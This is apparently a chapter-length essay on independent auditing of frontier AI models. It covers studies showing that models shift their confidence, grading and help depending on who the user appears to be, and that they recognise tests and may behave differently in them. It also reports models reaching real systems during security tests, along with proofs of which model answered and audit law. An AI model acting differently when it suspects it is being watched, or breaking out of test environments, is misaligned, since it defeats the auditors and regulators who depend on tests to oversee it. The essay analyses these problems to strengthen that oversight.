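In August 2026, Transluce published a study of this effect, *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. Coding assistants often give a model the user's email address, so the researchers used email addresses to present Claude with 280 users, adding a short note with each user's name and job. The users were 70 well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers; 70 invented people with the same employers; 70 celebrities from other fields; and 70 ordinary Americans.

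Each user gave Claude the same four kinds of task, with 100 items per set. Claude had to:

- choose what to do in an ethical dilemma and say how confident it was that it would really do it;
- estimate its chance of solving a difficult problem;
- grade another answer out of 10;
- respond to a request that might or might not be harmful.

None of these had anything to do with who was asking.

Compared with ordinary users, well-known AI people made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would follow through on its choices and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve hard problems. Claude also graded answers 0.11 points lower. These average differences are small, but with so many trials they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

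Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. That drop was nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, and gave her substantial help 8.1 points more often. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI, Claude was 14 points more suspicious and gave substantial help 13 points less often.

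The effect extends beyond Claude. When Zhong and colleagues tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence than they did for ordinary users. The drop was statistically significant for 16 of them after a correction for the number of models tested. But in a full repeat with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect. An auditor therefore can't just keep a list of names to avoid.

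Zhong and colleagues measured Claude's estimate of how likely it was to solve a problem but didn't check whether it solved fewer, so this study doesn't show that models hide their abilities from auditors. They also describe the behaviour as not obviously harmful so far. The results about borderline requests are more directly relevant to audits, because a misuse test run from a famous researcher's account could misrepresent how the model treats everyone else.

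Reading the transcripts would not have exposed the problem. A separate AI model checked Claude's reasoning in 14,066 trials and found that Claude mentioned being tested in 1.5 per cent of them and who the user was in 0.84 per cent. Each transcript looks ordinary by itself, and the differences appear only when someone compares hundreds of transcripts from trials that differ only in the user's name. Auditors can make this comparison only if they can run the model themselves.

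### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness raises a similar problem, since a model that detects a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets by Apollo and MATS, a research training programme. The study found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

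Telling a model that the situation is real may not stop it from suspecting a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, a 2026 paper, reports that models still showed evaluation awareness after researchers told them they were in real use. The paper also questions the usual explanation that models behave differently in tests because they are scheming. They may instead be trying to please the researchers by acting as the researchers seem to expect. An auditor would want to know which explanation is right, because a scheming model is much more dangerous, but in either case the test result is a poor guide to how the model will behave elsewhere.

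A model that recognizes a test can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model which thinks nothing real is at stake may agree more readily to harmful requests. Such a model would look more dangerous in a test than it is. So auditors can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is a bit worse than it appears.

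A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable warning either. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* reports that, across 32,000 runs with six models, test-like prompts predicted changes in refusal rates better than mentions of a test in the models' reasoning did. Zhong and colleagues found that the newest Claude and GPT models hardly ever mention the user's identity or the possibility of a test, although their behaviour still changes with the user. Older models were easier to monitor. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, mentioned the user's identity in 30 per cent of its reasoning.

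Models may be able to detect some testing methods. For example, researchers often write part of a conversation and present it to the model as its own earlier words. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests could be invalid if the model recognised the edited messages and acted on that knowledge.

Auditors can reduce these problems by testing the model under several identities, including ordinary ones, and on tasks drawn from real work. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in use. If the model refuses 30 per cent of borderline requests in tests but 10 per cent of similar requests from customers, the tests overstate how often it refuses in use, whatever the reason.

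### Experts and access to the model's internals

The Fourth Circuit doubted that judges could second-guess the military, and a judge would have even more trouble evaluating a capability test. Judge Doumar needed no military training to ask what Hamdi had meant by "if necessary". But most readers of a log of a failed hacking attempt would see only the failure, even when a professional hacker might see that the model was one small correction away from success. Even AISI, which has its own cyber specialists, brought in outside experts to build and review Zero Energy.

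A review needs more than one kind of expert. A biologist can tell whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory but may not notice that the harness kept deleting the model's notes. A machine-learning engineer would probably notice the deletions but might be impressed by advice that no biologist would follow.

Auditors also learn more if they can examine and alter the model itself. Abdelnabi and Salem developed a method for finding patterns of activity inside a model that are linked to test awareness, then strengthened or weakened those patterns to see how the model's behaviour changed. An auditor could run the same dangerous task twice, once normally and once with those patterns weakened. If the model did much better the second time, the original score was too low.

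This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or at least tools from the company that can do the same job. Researchers may also identify the wrong pattern, or only one of several, and changing a model's internal activity can make it less competent overall. So, as before, an improvement shows that the first test missed something, but the auditor learns little if the altered model does no better.

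### How soon a finding expires

A finding that a model can't do something dangerous may stop being true after the next update. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version with the same name completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had managed, in 3 of 10 attempts. An auditor who had certified in April that Mythos Preview couldn't do this would have been wrong about the model that customers later knew by that name.

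Rapid AI progress makes old findings unreliable even when nobody has updated the model they describe, because hard tests soon stop being hard. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since beaten the projections. AISI had also expected the Zero Energy test to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

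A negative finding can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Someone may build a better harness, as in the Booz Allen test, or computing may become cheap enough to allow 500 attempts instead of 10. A positive finding usually lasts longer, because a model that could break into a network in November can still break into the same network in December. But real networks may have better defenses by then, so even a positive finding can overstate the current danger.

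Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the conditions of a negative finding. For example, an auditor could write that a particular version failed 20 attempts, with a named harness and a budget of $500 per attempt, and that the finding lapses after three months or when the company changes the model or its tools. The company could rerun a small set of tests after every update while the auditor watches, and the auditor could do a full review if the results changed. This would be far cheaper than doing a full review after every update.

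### Secure places to test

A realistic test of a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. AISI published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent in one of AISI's own routine cyber tests, and in October it described changes to make its test environment more secure.

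A secure test environment is a set of computers that isolates the model from everything the testers haven't approved, and records what the model does. It protects other people's systems from the model. It can also let the auditor hide new test tasks from the company, which might otherwise train on them, and let the company keep its model from being copied. A second auditor can use the records to check what happened, if the model couldn't alter them.

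Isolating a model may make its score too low, though, because without internet access it can't look up a manual or download a tool, as a real attacker's model could. An artificial environment may also be easier to recognise as a test. AISI was right to keep the internet off throughout the Zero Energy test after the summer's incidents, but doing so is one more reason to treat the results as a minimum.

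Special hardware can provide some of the same protection. A secure enclave is a part of a chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner, and it can sign a statement identifying the program it ran. An enclave could run an auditor's tasks on a company's model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. The signed statement also would not show whether the program was a good test.

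### Proof of which model answered

An auditor who tests a model through a company's servers normally can't tell which model is answering. The company could send the auditor's questions to a safer model, or let the auditor test one version and release another. The auditor can't settle this from the answers alone, because two versions of a model may write very similar text.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that uses cryptography to solve this problem. It works as follows:

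1. The company runs a calculation on the model's weights and publishes the result, called a commitment. Like the hash of a sealed report, a commitment fixes the contents without revealing them.
2. The auditor sends the model a prompt and receives a reply.
3. The company produces a mathematical proof that the model behind the commitment turned that prompt into that reply.
4. The auditor checks the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

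Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and the auditor can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load that Anthropic tested.

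That takes too much computation to do for every reply, but earlier proofs of this kind were thousands of times slower than the model, and an auditor needs only a sample. If a company secretly used a different model for 1 per cent of its replies, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 replies chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one substitution. At the speed Pogorelec reports, one graphics processor could produce the 300 proofs in about 47 minutes. The company would have to save its replies before the auditor picked any, because otherwise it could use the right model only when it expected a check.

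The proofs could also help with old evidence. A company that had published a commitment before a test could later prove that the model wrote the answers in a transcript. This would make transcripts much harder to falsify and help auditors reach the higher AI Assurance Levels, where they rely less on the company's word. But it wouldn't reveal transcripts that the company had left out. A company could prove that the 12 transcripts it supplied were genuine without disclosing the other 48.

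FlashProve can also show when a finding may no longer apply. If the company changes the weights, they no longer match the old commitment, and the company can't produce valid proofs for the new model's replies. An auditor would know at once that customers were not using the model that passed. But a company can make a model more dangerous without changing the weights, by giving it better tools or removing a filter that blocks harmful answers, and the commitment would stay the same.

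Anthropic wrote and checked formal proofs of the main properties of the prototype's method, but it doesn't promise that its paper, the formal version and the working software all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The software that produces proofs for an auditor has not been formally checked. A fault in it could leak information about the weights, but shouldn't let a company deceive an auditor whose checking software is sound, because that software would reject a bad proof.

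Even a perfect system would prove only that a particular model gave a particular reply to a particular prompt. Suppose a model answers "I don't know how to do that" to a question about growing a virus, and the company proves that the reply is genuine. The auditor still has to judge whether the model really lacks this ability, whether a better prompt would have produced a useful answer, and whether the company has a stronger model that it never committed to.

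## What happens when a company refuses or an audit fails

A judge in a habeas corpus case can order the prisoner's release if the government can't justify holding him, a power that no AI auditor has. Before deciding, the judge can order the government to produce evidence and can punish officials who disobey, usually with fines or jail for contempt of court.

A federal judge in an ordinary lawsuit can also treat a disputed fact as settled against the side that withheld the evidence. The trial judge in *Reynolds* did this when the Air Force withheld its accident report. Higher courts can reverse a trial judge's orders, as they did in *Reynolds* and with Judge Doumar's demand for the military's files.

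Judges also depend on other people to carry out their orders. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered an army general to bring a prisoner, John Merryman, to court. When the general refused, Taney sent a marshal to arrest him for contempt, but the fort's guards turned the marshal away. Taney could only write an opinion and send it to President Lincoln. In 1974, however, the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to give his White House tapes to a trial judge for in camera review. Nixon complied, and resigned about two weeks later. He commanded the military, as Lincoln had, but openly defying the Court would have done him great political damage.

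Parliamentary committees have some of this power. A House of Commons committee can order people in Britain to hand over papers, but the House hasn't fined anyone since 1666. If Anthropic refuses again to show Byrne's committee METR's full report, the committee will have to rely mainly on embarrassing the company.

An auditor whose access depends on a contract with the company has even less power. The auditor can record the refusal in the report, publish whatever the contract allows, or resign. Apollo did something similar in December when it reported that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Resigning ends the auditor's access, so it helps the public only if people find out why. When a financial auditor leaves an American listed company, the company must announce it within four business days and describe any serious recent disagreements. It must also file a letter in which the auditor confirms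 or disputes the company's account. AI companies could easily accept the same rule, so that auditors would no longer leave without public notice.

### What a refusal shows

If the government refuses to produce a file in a habeas case, the judge decides on the remaining evidence. The government must justify the detention, so it loses if that evidence is too weak. AI safety auditors can apply the same rule by declining to confirm any claim for which they haven't seen enough evidence. Financial auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion.

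Concluding from a refusal that the company's claim is probably false requires a further inference. In ordinary lawsuits, a judge or jury may sometimes infer that a party withheld evidence because it was damaging, but generally not when a valid privilege protects it. An AI company can also have a good reason to refuse, so its refusal is weaker evidence against the claim if honest companies would often refuse too.

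In an invented example, 10 per cent of companies' safety claims are false, and companies refuse to show a key record for 60 per cent of false claims and 20 per cent of true ones. A refusal is then three times as likely if the claim is false. It raises the odds that the claim is false from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent, so the claim is still probably true.

Now suppose the auditor offers to read the record in a locked room at the company and take no notes away. That removes most honest reasons for refusing, so companies with true claims might refuse only 2 per cent of the time. If companies with false claims still refuse 60 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the chance that the claim is false to about 77 per cent. Offering in camera review is therefore useful even when the company refuses.

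A company that refuses to show auditors its evidence may still have some. Like the government in Hamdi, it might refuse as a matter of legal strategy, because one concession could commit it to many more. Auditors should therefore ask for the reason and publish it with the refusal.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the document has two pages, one of them for signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers of control:

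1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

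The Accord contains no penalties or deadlines. Under its third layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If the procedure in the hypothetical audit allowed the review team to discard the four tasks that the model had passed, an auditor could report that the control had operated as intended without asking whether the model was dangerous.

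The fourth layer could be stronger than the third, because a board can usually dismiss a chief executive and an auditor can't. But some boards have less power than others. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary commitments. Six competitors signed the same document within weeks of a series of alarming incidents, while Congress usually takes years to pass a law. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves room for later legislation. Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences, since a company that falsely tells customers or investors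 it has had an independent audit may be breaking existing laws against deception.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled, while Amodei stressed that it was only a start. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the executives ignored people who were already doing roughly what the second layer requires.

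Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the Accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does leave this gap. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the reports that developers publish about their systems. The developers did 68 per cent of these evaluations themselves, and some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The Accord's third layer does not clearly rule out such funding.

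### How companies respond to bad findings

The best evidence on whether companies act voluntarily comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the researchers classed 211 as adverse. An adverse finding came from a test, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.

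Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each of these, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly and attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86 per cent). They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

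The 86 per cent figure may overstate the share of risks that companies ignored, because a company may have fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the outsider who found it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 significant risks, or 43 per cent of the total, would still have gone without a proper response. The sample also leaves out findings that never became public. Companies may have fixed some of these before the evaluator published, and confidentiality agreements may have kept others out of the report, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 86 per cent.

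Deciding whether a response is proportionate also takes judgement, and other researchers might have decided differently. Still, a company can easily write that it changed a safeguard because an evaluator found a weakness. If companies usually act on such findings, it is odd that they seldom say so. A rule requiring companies to respond in writing to each adverse finding within, say, 30 days would resolve much of the uncertainty about whether they act.

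### What the law requires

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's summary from October 2026, describes new laws in Illinois, California and Virginia. Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires companies to let auditors in. Frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year, and the law sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results.

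California has begun by regulating the auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on auditor standards, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars unregistered people or companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but together they could stop a company from choosing an unqualified one. Virginia has only told a commission to recommend a licensing system, so its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

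In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more detailed plan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It is a discussion draft and has no legal force. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is backed by a binding law, the AI Act. The draft and the European rules compare with the Accord as follows.

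| | White House Accord | Federal draft | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must admit an auditor? | The companies that signed, voluntarily | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that signed the code, for their most powerful models, with exceptions |
| What may the company withhold? | No rule | It may limit the auditor's access to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, if the limits are narrow | It may redact its report to the regulator only where national-security law requires |
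| Who receives the full report? | A committee of the company's board | A federal AI centre, and the auditor must describe any limits on access | The EU's AI Office receives the company's own report on the model |
| What follows a bad finding? | The committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem | The auditor recommends corrections and the company must report its response | The Commission can require fixes or have the model withdrawn |

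The federal draft describes the audit in the most detail. Every six months, each large developer would hire an auditor licensed by the federal centre. The auditor could ask for unredacted records and interview staff. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell the centre, which is a good way to deal with findings that go out of date. The centre could also order extra audits, for instance to check whether someone else could reproduce a result.

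A company that refused to hire an auditor or withheld necessary evidence could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A year of refusal would cost at most $365 million for a single violation, which is 73 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but 0.7 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. The richest companies could afford that, so an injunction is the more serious threat to them. The attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply, and a company that disobeyed the order would be in contempt, like an official who defies a habeas judge.

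The draft is much weaker once the auditor has seen the evidence and found a problem. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the auditor finds that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general can seek the same penalties and an injunction. The draft sets no penalty for a framework that the auditor finds too weak, though the centre could write rules requiring corrections. The company in the hypothetical audit could face penalties because it never convened the panel of biologists that its policy promised, and it would have been at less risk if it had never promised one.

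Auditors would also risk little by approving a model carelessly. The draft makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they audited, unless someone proves wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the threat of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful, and under the draft the main threat to auditors would be losing their licence. The developer would still choose its auditor, so it could look for a lenient licensed one.

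The public would see very little of the audit. The draft doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report, and the centre's copy would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The draft protects employees who report violations to regulators, Congress or their managers, with reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliates. It doesn't mention employees who report violations to the auditor, even though the auditor is the person most likely to ask them about violations.

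On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The Act also includes independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 17 September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

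A federal law could also remove some of the protection that states have added. The June draft would stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Its definition of development includes a company's decision, before release, about whether a model meets its safety thresholds, so Illinois could probably no longer require audits of that decision. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Giving up state protections might be worthwhile if the federal audits were better, but the draft's audit rules would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

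The European rules are stronger after a bad finding. Companies that sign the code promise to have qualified outside evaluators test each model that poses a "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such a risk. Signatories can skip the outside testing if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception matters while there are so few auditors. Signing is optional, and Meta declined when the code came out, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

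The Act lets the Commission demand documents, request access to a model's source code, and test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A company can incur the maximum just by refusing access. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

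### A power to block releases

Anthropic has asked for the US government to have a similar power. In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* compulsory testing by a qualified third party for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

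Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before passengers fly in it. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected could run the tests. He said Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had proved that the risks were real.

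A power to block release would fix the main weakness in the federal draft by giving a bad finding a direct consequence. But an AI model that failed its audit could still write code for its developer, so a regulator would also need some control over internal use.

Officials might also block a safe model because they misread a test or disliked the company. Amodei wanted safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, and he has some reason to worry, since Basu calls him a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. An established developer might also benefit from tests that smaller rivals can't afford. A high enough threshold would exempt most small companies, but it wouldn't protect a large company that officials disliked.

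### A regulator or a court

An auditor's request can gain legal force in two main ways. The auditor could report to a regulator that can compel the company to produce evidence, or either side could take a dispute to a judge, who would read the evidence in camera and decide whether the auditor should have it.

Suppose the company in the hypothetical audit refuses to hand over the transcripts of the 15 biological tasks that its model wouldn't attempt, arguing that they reveal how its safeguards work. If there were a regulator, its inspector could order the company to produce the transcripts and read them at the company's offices that week. The inspector might have seen similar transcripts at three other companies and know whether this one's worries were normal. If the transcripts revealed another problem, the inspector could immediately ask for more.

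If a court handled the dispute, the company would give the judge the transcripts under seal, along with an index that the auditor could read. A security-cleared lawyer would argue for disclosure, and the judge could appoint a biologist to help. The judge would publish reasons for the decision, and the losing side could appeal. Other companies and auditors would know what to expect in the next dispute.

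The court would probably be more neutral, because a judge has no duty to promote AI. Under the federal draft, the centre that licenses auditors would also have to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI, which gives it a reason not to find too many problems. But a judge decides only the disputes that someone brings, and auditors can't ask for a record they don't know about, while a regulator can inspect the building and look for it.

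Courts are also slow. Almost two years passed between Doumar's first demand and the Supreme Court's ruling, and an AI company may release several models in that time. The rule that applies until the final judgment can therefore matter more than the judgment itself. Delay helped the government in Hamdi's case because he stayed in jail during the appeals, and it would help an AI company that could release its model while it appealed.

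It would make sense to use both the regulator and the courts. The regulator would order the company to produce the evidence, and the company could ask a judge to review the order within, say, ten days. For claims where a mistake could be catastrophic, the company couldn't release the model in the meantime. The delay would give it a strong reason to argue its case quickly and to offer a substitute for any passage that was too dangerous to hand over. The same court could hear a company's complaint that the regulator had blocked its model for political reasons, and could read both sides' secret evidence.

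### Where national security could bring deference back

A company that could expect little deference from courts might benefit from their deference to the government. The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, which can use it to protect evidence that someone else holds, as it did with the former CIA contractors in *Zubaydah*. If a regulator or an injured customer sued an AI company over a hacking model, the government could object that the test results would help an enemy. Under *Reynolds*, a judge might accept that objection without reading the results. Even when the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes, it stressed that he hadn't claimed they contained military or diplomatic secrets.

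The government could also control who does the audit. If it classified a model's test results, auditors would need security clearances to read them. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the executive has broad discretion over clearances, and courts have since been reluctant to second-guess it. Officials could exclude a critical auditor by refusing a clearance, and might never have to give a convincing reason.

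Secrecy in one country could also weaken an audit in another. The EU code lets a company redact its report to the AI Office where national-security laws require it. If American officials classified the results of a hacking test under the federal testing framework, an American company might have to withhold them from the AI Office, even if it wanted to share them.

The federal draft also leaves a gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. An auditor could examine what might happen if criminals misused a model but might have no mandate to examine the army's use of it. The government may need to keep its military plans from a private auditor, but someone independent of the people who want to use the model should still check whether the model stays under control.

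The courts' reasons for deferring in these cases mostly concern the danger of disclosure, which has no bearing on whether a test was fair. A cleared auditor with the right expertise should therefore still read the evidence. If the government won't allow that, the auditor should record the company's claim as unverified. The government could still use the model and take responsibility for the risk, but the company shouldn't be able to tell its other customers that the model passed the audit.
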